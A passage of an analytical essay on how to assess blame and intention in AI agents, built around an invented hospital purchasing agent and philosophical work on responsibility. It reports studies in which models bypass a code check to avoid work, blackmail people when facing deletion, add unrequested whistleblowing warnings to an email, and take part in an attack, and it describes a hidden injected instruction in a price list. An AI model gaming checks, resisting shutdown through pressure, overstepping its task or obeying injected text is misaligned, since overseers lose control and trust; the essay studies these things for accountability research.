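| What the agent foresaw | Chance of shortage if it switches | Chance if it renews | Degree of blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 30% risk | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
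| A certain shortage | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 |
| Nothing, using its own probabilities | Same as if it renews | Same as if it switches | 0 |
| Nothing, using the probabilities it should have had | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

Judging an agent by its own probabilities can understate its blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who drives after several beers, sincerely believing that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. The patient has a heart condition that the warnings mention, and dies. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had, which he would have learned from the warnings. An assessor can use their formula with whichever probabilities he or she thinks appropriate.

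A reasoning trace can help establish the agent's own probabilities. If the agent wrote that the clinic had a 30% chance of running short, and used that figure in a calculation that led to the order, an assessor has some reason to start from it. But the trace can't establish what the agent should have believed. That depends on what the stock figures and delivery records showed, what the agent was told to check, and how much checking we can expect of a careful buyer. If nothing available to the agent connected the order with the clinic, the probabilities it should have had were also equal, and its score is 0 whichever set of probabilities we use.

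The agent that overlooked the clinic gets 0 on its own probabilities but 0.20 on the probabilities it should have had, the same as an agent that consciously accepted the risk. The Model Penal Code treats conscious risk-taking as worse than oversight, so an assessor who agrees with the Code should report both figures for the first agent, because the 0 distinguishes it from the second.

Two parties to the same decision can also have different information. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adapts the degree of blameworthiness to decisions that people and AI systems make together, and bases each party's share on what that party could have known. If a manager approved the switch knowing that the new supplier was about to lose its drivers, and the agent could not have found this out, the manager would get a higher score than the agent for the same order.

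Costs raise a similar difficulty, because the formula measures them by the agent's own preferences. An agent that cared a great deal about saving money would find renewing very costly, so it would get a larger discount on its blame. This seems wrong, since an excessive love of saving may be what we blame it for. An assessor could avoid the problem by using the cost that a reasonable buyer would assign to the price difference.

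The formula also leaves out what the agent was trying to achieve. If the shortage was certain, the score is 0.76 whether the agent accepted it to get the saving or switched to cause it. By the same measure, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully to blame for that one death, even though the aim was to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise this limit, and they treat blameworthiness as only one ingredient of moral responsibility and define intention separately.

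### Two assassins

The formula gives each agent a low score when many agents together cause a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a fishing fleet catches so many fish that the stock collapses. A fisherman who justifiably expected the others to overfish gets a very low score, because his restraint would probably have made no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fleet as a single agent, which would give it a score close to 1, and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave the details to further research.

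Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, prefers to change the definition for individuals. He starts with two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, but both seem responsible. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will not shoot, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also counts both as responsible. By his own estimate, each assassin raises the chance of death from 0.9 to 1, so d is 0.1, small but not zero.

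Now suppose the first assassin is slightly faster, and the second bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed. Suppose also that each assassin was certain the other would shoot. By their own probabilities, the victim was going to die whatever either of them did, so d is 0 for both. Nobody would then be to blame for the murder, a result Beckers finds unacceptable.

On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

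- made the outcome less likely
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause

The first assassin believed that holding fire would not save the victim. He is still responsible, because if he had held fire, someone else would have done the killing. The second assassin is not responsible for the death, because his bullet missed, but Beckers adds that shooting was still blameworthy.

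This definition needs an account of causation that works when there is a backup, because the victim would have died even if the first assassin had not fired. Roughly, Beckers counts an action as a cause if a chain of events leads from it to the outcome and some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same chain. Each event in the chain must be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the next. The first assassin's shot counts as a cause because it sent the bullet that hit the victim, and holding fire would not have done so.

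Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. He compares the action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, choosing among ties the one that makes the agent least likely to cause it:

degree of responsibility = rise in the chance of the outcome + α × rise in the chance of causing it

The number α is the weight given to causing the outcome, and Beckers does not specify its value. If the rise in the chance of causing the outcome is negative, it counts as 0. Assuming the first assassin was sure that his shot would kill, he scores 0 + α × 1 = α.

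Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that nobody should be completely certain what someone else will do. They say something similar about an election in which the army will probably install its own candidate if he loses. But even if the first assassin were only 99% sure that the other would kill the victim, their formula would give him a score of 0.01, which is still very low for murder.

Beckers gives the chance of the outcome priority over the chance of causing it, and explains why with a bomb that either of two people can set off. One of them turns on a switch, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Because of how the switches are wired, this also lowers the chance that his own choice will be the cause from 0.6 to 0.4. It would be absurd to excuse him on that basis, because an agent could then reduce its responsibility by making a disaster more likely, as long as someone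 else would probably be the cause.

The disagreement matters for groups of artificial agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Roughly 700 agents were involved, so it may well have been right that the attack would go on without it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, that belief would leave it with almost no blame for the break-in. Under Beckers's definition, it could still be responsible if its actions helped cause the break-in and it knew it could have stayed out.

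Both definitions assume that the agent could have acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about free will and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly.

### Blame without alternatives

People accused of doing wrong often say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces the appeal of these excuses to the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action they could not have avoided.

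Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that this principle is false. He begins with a man called Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have forced him to do it, but he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

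A critic might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself, so he will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Black could then hypnotize Jones, or manipulate his brain directly, to make him decide on the action and perform it. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what he did, so it seems unreasonable to excuse Jones.

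Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose the hospital group's finance department has installed a program that monitors the purchasing agent's trace. If the agent starts to favour the old supplier, the program rewrites the trace so that the agent switches to the new one. On the day of the order, the agent favours the new supplier from the start, so the program does nothing. On Frankfurt's view, the program's presence does not excuse the agent. An investigator should therefore check whether the program intervened, not just whether someone had installed it.

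The two formal definitions work fairly well in this case if the agent does not know about the program. The agent then believes that its choice makes a difference, so its degree of blameworthiness is still 0.20. If it knows that the program will certainly force the switch, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure falls to 0, because the risk is 0.30 whatever the agent tries. They accept the same result for Jones. If he must be certain that Black would succeed, he is not blameworthy for the death he causes, even though he intends it. Frankfurt would probably disagree, because the Jones who received the threat knew about it and was still responsible.

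Defenders of the original principle reply that Frankfurt's example still leaves Jones a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black has to detect some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign. Similarly, the purchasing agent could have written a sentence in favour of the old supplier before the program intervened.

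Fischer (2010) argues in *Precis of My Way* that a mere flicker is too slight to be the basis of responsibility. If the alternative is an event that is accidental from the agent's point of view, it is hard to see how having it could give the agent control. A sentence in the trace favouring the old supplier might seem more substantial, since it could be part of the agent's deliberation. But the program could use a probe of the model's internal activity to intervene before the trace showed any sign of favouring the old supplier.

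### Control as responsiveness to reasons

If Frankfurt is right, control can't just mean having alternatives. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza argue that control depends on the process that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism. They require the mechanism to respond to reasons and to be the agent's own.

Fischer illustrates this with a car whose steering is broken so that it can only go right. The driver, who doesn't know this, wants to turn right, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner as usual. He could not have made the car go left, but he still steered it right. If he had turned the wheel during a seizure, he would not have been steering. Fischer calls the driver's control guidance control, as opposed to regulative control, which also requires the power to make the car go another way. Fischer thinks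 responsibility requires only guidance control.

To find out whether an agent responds to reasons, we imagine different circumstances but keep its process of choosing the same. In the case of the monitored order, we ask how the agent's ordinary process would have responded to other facts. We leave out the monitoring program because it never became part of that process.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions in detail. One is receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons. Suppose you pay $50 for a concert ticket. If it had cost $5 million, you would presumably have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy. The reasons you would recognise must also form an understandable pattern. If you saw that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was, something would be wrong with your grasp of the reason. At least some of the reasons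 you can recognise must also be moral.

The other condition is reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set a much lower standard here, requiring only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts differently for that reason. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

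### Changing one reason and running the model again

*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) claims that language models can adjust their behaviour when they receive new reasons. An experimenter can test this directly for a particular agent and reason by changing one fact and rerunning the model. With a person, we usually have to imagine what the same process would have done if that fact had been different.

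Suppose the hospital group varies only the clinic's insulin stock and runs the agent 100 times with each figure. These results are invented.

| Clinic's stock when the agent orders | Runs in which the trace counts the risk of shortage against switching | Runs in which the agent renews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 4 | 3 |
| Two weeks | 61 | 9 |
| Three days | 97 | 15 |

The traces suggest that the agent is receptive to the clinic's need in an understandable pattern, because the risk comes up more often as the stock falls. An agent that raised the risk when the clinic had a three-day supply but not when the fridge was empty would be like the person who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

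Its reactivity is poor, since it sends the order to the unreliable supplier 85% of the time even with three days' stock left. It may still satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, because the number of renewals rises from 3 to 15 as the need becomes urgent, and their standard requires only one situation in which the agent acts on the reason. Many philosophers have criticised the claim behind this standard, and Fischer says that he could give it up without losing the main points of his theory. The rates are more useful than a single success for assessing an artificial agent. A hospital that knows its agent acts on an urgent need only 15% of the time has good reason not to rely on it, whether or not the agent counts as reactive.

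*Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the related point that a machine may represent complex moral judgments without controlling the matters they concern. To control them, it must be able to take the action it judges better. The purchasing agent might write excellent paragraphs about the clinic but fail to renew the contract because the ordering software rejects contracts above a certain price. The group would need to rule out such obstacles before blaming the agent for poor reactivity.

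The traces are also imperfect evidence of receptivity. If the orders changed with the stock but the traces never mentioned it, the agent would still have responded to the information in some way. An agent could also write about the risk without treating it as a reason. The results for a three-day supply would look the same whether the agent recognised the reason and failed to act on it or had only learned that a purchasing trace should mention patients. The group could gather more evidence by showing the agent the same order as another buyer's work. If the agent regularly objected, and objected more strongly as the stock fell, it would be harder to believe that it can't recognise the reason.

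The experiment must also vary the specific reason that the agent is blamed for ignoring. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He responds to plenty of reasons, so he seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason that he could not recognise.

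Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's blind spot is too strange to count as an understandable pattern. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, even though he knows their pain matters. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory should at least require the agent to be able to recognise the reason that actually applied.

Similarly, the purchasing agent might respond well to low stock at every clinic except one, perhaps because that clinic's records use an unusual format. Tests on the other clinics would not reveal the problem. To judge whether the agent could have responded to this clinic's need, the group has to alter this clinic's records without changing their format.

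### What repeated runs show

Running the agent repeatedly without changing anything shows only whether it could have acted differently in the same circumstances. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the same agent might switch in 94 runs and renew in 6, all with the same information. The 6 runs show that it could have renewed, but not that it would have done so for a good reason, since the reasons were the same in all 100 runs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that such variation is choice. Even someone who disagrees can accept Fischer's point that an accidental alternative adds nothing to an agent's control.

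Getting the same result every time does not show a lack of control either. Developers can turn off random selection so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. An agent with this setting might switch in every run when the clinic has six weeks' stock and renew in every run when it has three days'. It would be highly responsive to the clinic's need, even though repeating either case would always produce the same order. Fischer similarly argues that people's responsibility should not depend on whether the laws of nature make events 99% or 100% probable.

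Measuring the effect of a change still requires repeated runs. Even if none of 100 runs produced a renewal, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

Keeping the mechanism the same can also be difficult. If the developer has updated the model since the order, the group may be testing a different process. If the altered records look artificial, the agent may treat the case as an exercise. Fischer relies on our intuitions about when two mechanisms are the same. These work well enough for clear cases, but they don't settle whether a model that writes a trace before ordering uses the same mechanism when it orders immediately.

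### Whether the mechanism is the agent's own

Rerunning the model helps much less with the ownership condition. Fischer includes it to cover cases where someone responds well to reasons only because another person is secretly stimulating their brain. In his view, reasoning under such mind control is not the person's own.

He thinks that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it. This involves having certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects in the world. He stresses that they must actually have these beliefs, and that saying certain things is not enough.

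That makes it difficult to test a language model. The purchasing agent will probably write "I take responsibility for this order" if the nurse asks it to, but that is not evidence of the required beliefs, since the model could have learned to produce the sentence from human apologies. The hospital group could watch the agent's later behavior, such as whether it checks the clinic's stock more carefully, but developers could train an agent to do this after a complaint without giving it any view of itself.

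Experiments can detect some failures of ownership. Suppose someone at the new supplier hid an instruction in its price list telling any software that read the list to place an order. If the agent switches when the instruction is there and renews when the group removes it, the order resulted from outside interference that the agent may not have recognised. This resembles Fischer's cases of secret manipulation, although here the manipulation works through text the agent reads.

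If the agent also switches without the hidden instruction, that rules out the instruction as a source of interference, but it does not establish that the mechanism is the agent's own. Its developers shaped the whole process through training without its consent, though children do not consent to their upbringing either. Secret brain stimulation interferes with a person who already has a way of deciding, whereas training creates the model's way of deciding. It is therefore unclear whether training is more like manipulation or more like growing up, and rerunning the agent would not settle this.

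### The alternatives in the trace

The degree of blameworthiness depends on which alternatives the agent had, but a trace shows at most which ones it considered. Suppose the purchasing agent compared only switching and renewing. It could also have bought the clinic a month's reserve of insulin before switching, which would have reduced the chance of a shortage to 0.06 and cost 4 more than switching alone. Relative to this alternative, the agent's blame is (0.30 − 0.06) × 0.96 = 0.23. This is higher than its blame relative to renewing, 0.20, so it becomes the agent's degree of blameworthiness, even though the reserve does not appear in the trace.

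The group should check the agent's permissions, its budget and the commands its software accepts to find out whether it had this alternative. A trace can mislead, because the agent might consider phoning the clinic when it had no way to make a call, or not mention the reserve when it could have ordered it with one command.

The trace is more useful for explaining why the agent did not take an alternative. If the agent considered the reserve and rejected it as unnecessary, the group can look for the mistake in the agent's estimate of the risk. If the trace never mentions the reserve, the group could run the agent again with a reminder that reserves are available. If the agent then usually buys one, it was able to take the alternative but did not think of it. Whether that excuses the agent depends on whether it should have thought of the reserve without a reminder.

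Only a few of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts considered alerting a human. Before blaming the others for not alerting one, an assessor would also need to know whether they had any way to do so.

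## When does a system intend an outcome, and how can intention be tested?

Suppose the purchasing agent knows that switching suppliers will leave the clinic without insulin. Its degree of blameworthiness is then 0.76 whether it switches to save money or to cause the shortage. Most people would think much worse of it in the second case, where the shortage is intended rather than a side effect.

Computer scientists who try to define this difference often start by asking whether someone would still want to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If not, they acted for the sake of that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants but wouldn't want to if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy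 Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

### The shortage accepted and the shortage sought

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this idea into a calculation. They suppose that an alternative action would produce certain outcomes exactly as the chosen action does. If the alternative would then be at least as good by the agent's preferences, and no smaller set of outcomes would make it so, the agent acted in order to affect those outcomes.

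Suppose the shortage is certain if the purchasing agent switches and will not happen if it renews. In one version, the agent writes that it accepts the shortage to get the saving. It values the saving at 20 and the shortage at −5, so switching is worth 15. In another version, it writes that it wants the shortage because the hospital group will then close the clinic. It again values the saving at 20, and it values the closure at 50. The shortage matters to it only because it leads to the closure, so switching is worth 70.

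| What renewing would guarantee | Value of renewing if the agent accepts the shortage | Value of renewing if the agent seeks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| The saving | 20 | 20 |
| The shortage | −5 | 50 |
| Both | 15 | 70 |
| *Value of switching, for comparison* | *15* | *70* |

If the agent merely accepts the shortage, guaranteeing the saving is enough to make renewing better than switching. Guaranteeing the shortage only makes renewing worse. Guaranteeing both would also make renewing as good as switching, but the saving alone is enough. The agent therefore intended the saving but not the shortage.

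If the agent seeks the shortage, neither guarantee alone would stop it from switching. With the saving guaranteed, it would still switch to get the clinic closed, and with the shortage guaranteed, it would still switch to save money. Renewing reaches 70 only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intended both. Testing each outcome separately would wrongly imply that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were sure to die anyway.

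Lack of intent to cause the shortage is not a full defence. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Lawyers also speak of indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, such as passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance. The Model Penal Code would treat an agent that accepts the shortage as a certain result of its actions as acting with knowledge.

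### Choosing what to compare and what to count

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, what an agent intends depends partly on which alternative its action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

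The purchasing agent faced a similar choice when it refused a second supplier that was equally cheap and would have kept the clinic stocked. An agent that wants the clinic to close values that offer at 20. If the shortage were guaranteed even with this supplier, the offer's value would rise to 70, the same as that of the supplier the agent chose, so on this comparison it intended only the shortage. The earlier comparison explains why the agent left its old supplier, while this one explains why it chose one new supplier over the other.

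Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest comparing an action with the morally right one. They imagine someone who saves one person and keeps his new shoes clean when he could have saved two others and ruined the shoes. If we compare his action with doing nothing, he intended to save that person, and if we compare it with saving the other two, he also intended to protect his shoes. For the purchasing agent, the right comparison might be buying the clinic a reserve of insulin before switching, even if the agent never considered that option.

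An assessor must also decide which events to treat as separate outcomes. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits the man on the loop. If the model separates hitting the man from killing him, anyone who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model treats them as one event, anyone who pulls the lever intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-event model suits a person who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

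*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, argues that people can intend one thing without intending another that they know to be equivalent. This seems right in general, but it could excuse too much. The purchasing agent might write that it wanted an empty fridge on the day of the inspection and never wanted patients to go without insulin. It would be strange if the agent could avoid a bad intention by describing its plan in finer detail.

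Another problem arises when the agent values a means as well as the end. Suppose it wants the closure but also values the shortage itself at 10. Switching is now worth 80. If renewing guaranteed the saving and the shortage, it would also be worth 80, because the shortage would cause the closure. The closure is therefore never part of the smallest sufficient set, so by this definition the agent did not intend it, even though it wanted the closure most. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who studies to get good grades and a job, and solve the problem by adding a separate variable for the pleasure of the good grades. Ward and colleagues keep the rule about smallest sets, so their definition needs the same change.

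### Outcomes the agent could not influence

The calculation so far identifies what an agent was trying to affect, but not always which result it was trying to get. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, which defines the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible.

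Ward and colleagues object that the best possible result may be one the agent has no power over. Their example is a program that recommends videos and tries to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program a very high reward and is its best possible result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the program intended this, though nothing it recommends makes anyone fall asleep. The definition also implies that the program did not intend ordinary viewing, even though it chose the videos to produce that.

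To avoid this, Ward and colleagues ask what the agent intended in each setting, meaning each way the chance events might turn out. They guarantee the outcome in some settings but not others, and look for the smallest set of guaranteed settings that makes the alternative as good as what the agent chose.

Suppose that the purchasing agent seeks the shortage, but deliveries now depend on chance. In some weeks only the new supplier fails. In others a flood blocks the road, and the clinic will run short whoever supplies it. A shortage serves the agent's goal in either kind of week, but the agent intentionally causes one only when the new supplier alone fails, because its order makes no difference during a flood. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome by their definition, its decision was a cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the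 world.

An agent can intend an unlikely outcome. For example, an agent that switches in the hope of a shortage can intend the shortage even if the chance of one is only 30%.

### Testing intention without knowing the agent's mind

The definition in this form is subjective, because it depends on what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues show why beliefs matter with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to run him over, because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

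Nobody can yet reliably read such beliefs from inside a language model, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The tester changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have changed its behaviour, the agent intended the outcome. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's goals in advance.

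The two definitions agree under strict assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best action by its own preferences however the tester changes the situation. It must also stick to its original action only when that action is strictly better. The second assumption matters for the agent that seeks the shortage. When the tester guarantees both outcomes, switching and renewing are worth 70 each, and an agent that kept switching out of habit would seem to have intended neither outcome. A small drawback to switching, such as an hour of paperwork, would break the tie.

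The hospital group would already have done part of this test if it had rerun the agent with equal prices, which guarantees the saving. If the agent stopped switching, it had switched to save money. If it kept switching, the group could keep the prices equal and also tell the agent that the clinic's closure was already decided.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. When a coin was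 directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to get the coin. The two agents would have behaved alike in the first agent's training levels. Ward and colleagues admit that their definition requires checking every possible combination of outcomes, which is not feasible in practice.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the model had intended to make the user seek help.

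In another test, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". The model hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" when it succeeded. These are single conversations from 2024, and Ward and colleagues do not report how often the model behaved this way.

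Their last example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, but given avoiding harm more weight than being helpful once the user mentioned C-4.

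A control like the apple in the other test would help to separate these explanations. If GPT-4 also refused when the user named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, the name alone would explain the change. The hospital group's test needs a similar control, because telling the agent that the clinic will close guarantees the closure but may also make the agent give less weight to keeping the clinic supplied.

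### Tests on newer models

Because language models choose words partly at random, a single changed answer proves little. Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that what a model would have done with a different input is just the range of outputs it gives when run on that input, regardless of what it did the first time.

Others prefer methods that keep the imagined output close to the real one. Suppose the purchasing agent switches in 60% of runs normally and in 30% when the prices are equal. If it switched in a given run, the chance that it would also have switched at equal prices is 30% for Beckers. A method that assumes equal prices never turn a renewal into a switch gives 50%, because the 30 switches in every 100 runs must all come from the original 60. The overall switching rate halves under either method, so the gap matters little for judging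 whether price affects the agent, but it matters more for judging whether price was decisive for one particular order.

More recent studies have tested a wider range of motives. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email that a company was about to send to investors. A legal file revealed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never did so.

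Ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation all appeared in the model's reasoning. Removing the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, though ethics was not the reason that appeared most often. Only removing several motives together cut the rate to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other motives had been removed. Testing motives one at a time can therefore miss some of them, as it would with an agent that wants both a saving and a closure.

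The rate also depended on who would receive the email. It was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters, since a model acting only on ethical grounds should warn different recipients at more similar rates.

These experiments mostly remove a consideration rather than guarantee an outcome. Removing the ethical content shows that it influenced the model, but not what the model intended to achieve. To find that out, a tester could tell the model that the investors had already read the legal file. If the model then left the email alone, it had probably been trying to inform them. If it still added the warning, it may have been trying to avoid writing something misleading.

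*Model Incrimination* (2026) extends this work to six situations in which models do something worrying. The investigators read the reasoning for possible motives, then change the situation to test them. Because nobody knows the true motives, they rely on agreement between separate experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a companion essay, describes one of the cases. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and save its changes, but errors already in the code prevented it from saving them. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote that fixing them would be a lot of work.

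The system cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The investigators also looked for signs that it knew its developer would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had cheated. They conclude that it was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it knew it was doing wrong. They stress that they could easily be mistaken, since it may have suspected a test or not understood what the choice of review meant.

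### What a stated plan adds

The behavioural test can only check outcomes that somebody thinks to check. A hospital group that saw only the order would probably test the price, and might never think of closure. If the group also saw a trace that mentioned closure, it would know to test that next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly argues that in all such investigations, even if investigators could use a trace to answer every yes-or-no question about a model correctly, they would still need to read it to know what to ask.

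Reading a model's transcript is also hard to improve on as a method. Anthropic had AI agents read a transcript and judge whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that also had tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than an agent with only the transcript.

A plan can also help distinguish intended effects from side effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test on which agents intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. If the purchasing agent writes, "If the clinic copes, this will have been pointless," it intends the shortage. If it writes that it hopes the clinic can borrow some insulin, the shortage is probably a side effect.

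A rival tradition, which began with the philosopher Michael Bratman, puts plans at the centre of intention. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque summed up their version in 1990 as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists some of the roles intentions play on this view. People who intend something track whether they are succeeding and rule out plans that would get in the way. They need not do either for a side effect they expect but don't intend.

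This suggests testing for intention by watching what the agent does after the order. Suppose that a neighbouring hospital lends the clinic some insulin. An agent that intended the shortage should notice and try something else, perhaps delaying the next delivery too, whereas an agent that only accepted the shortage has no reason to interfere. Ward and colleagues find this tradition less useful for systems that learn from data, because it usually starts from intention without defining it. There is no consensus on a definition, and according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), one well-known textbook calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

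The plan and the behaviour may also conflict. Suppose only the saving appears in the trace, but the agent still switches when the prices are equal. Once the group has checked that the agent noticed the new price, it should rely on the behaviour rather than the trace, because something other than the saving was enough to make the agent switch, as with the manager's email.

The reverse conflict is harder to judge. Suppose the agent writes that it wants the clinic closed, but it renews as soon as the prices are equal, even though only switching would close it. The stated wish seems to have had little to do with the order. There are real cases like this. Some models blackmail people in tests where they face deletion, and their reasoning may mention self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study by Macar and colleagues in which sentences about self-preservation had a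 negligible effect on how often models blackmailed people. In another study it cites, removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

Ignoring the wish for closure would still be unwise, because what a model writes can change what it does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted models partway through reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence recommending their second choice. Models always switched to the second choice when their confidence in the first was below 70%, and they switched 62.5% of the time even when it was at least 95%. A remark about wanting the clinic closed doesn't name a supplier in the way the added sentence named a move. But an agent that rereads its notes before each order could eventually act on a wish that had no effect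 the first time.

Putting better words into a trace doesn't reliably produce better behaviour either. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied models bidding in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A model's stated plan predicted the direction of its bid. But instructing models to reason about the worst case raised the share of worst-case language from 2% to 43% and left the average bid almost unchanged. If the hospital group told its agent to write about patients before ordering, the traces would probably mention patients more often, but the orders might stay the same.

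### Are there intentions to find?

All these definitions assume that an agent's preferences are stable enough to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent picks whatever has the highest expected value for it, and the behavioural test assumes that it keeps doing so when the situation changes. Language models often don't meet these assumptions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested do not fully use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent still performed well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, but that irrelevant features resembling a goal could distract it.

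The test can be wrong about an agent like this in two ways. The agent may want the saving but not notice that the old supplier has matched the price, so the saving looks irrelevant to its choice. Or a stray phrase in the altered record may change its order and make some other outcome look intended. A sceptic could also argue that the agent has no underlying motive, and that each prompt simply sets off a different pattern of reasoning.

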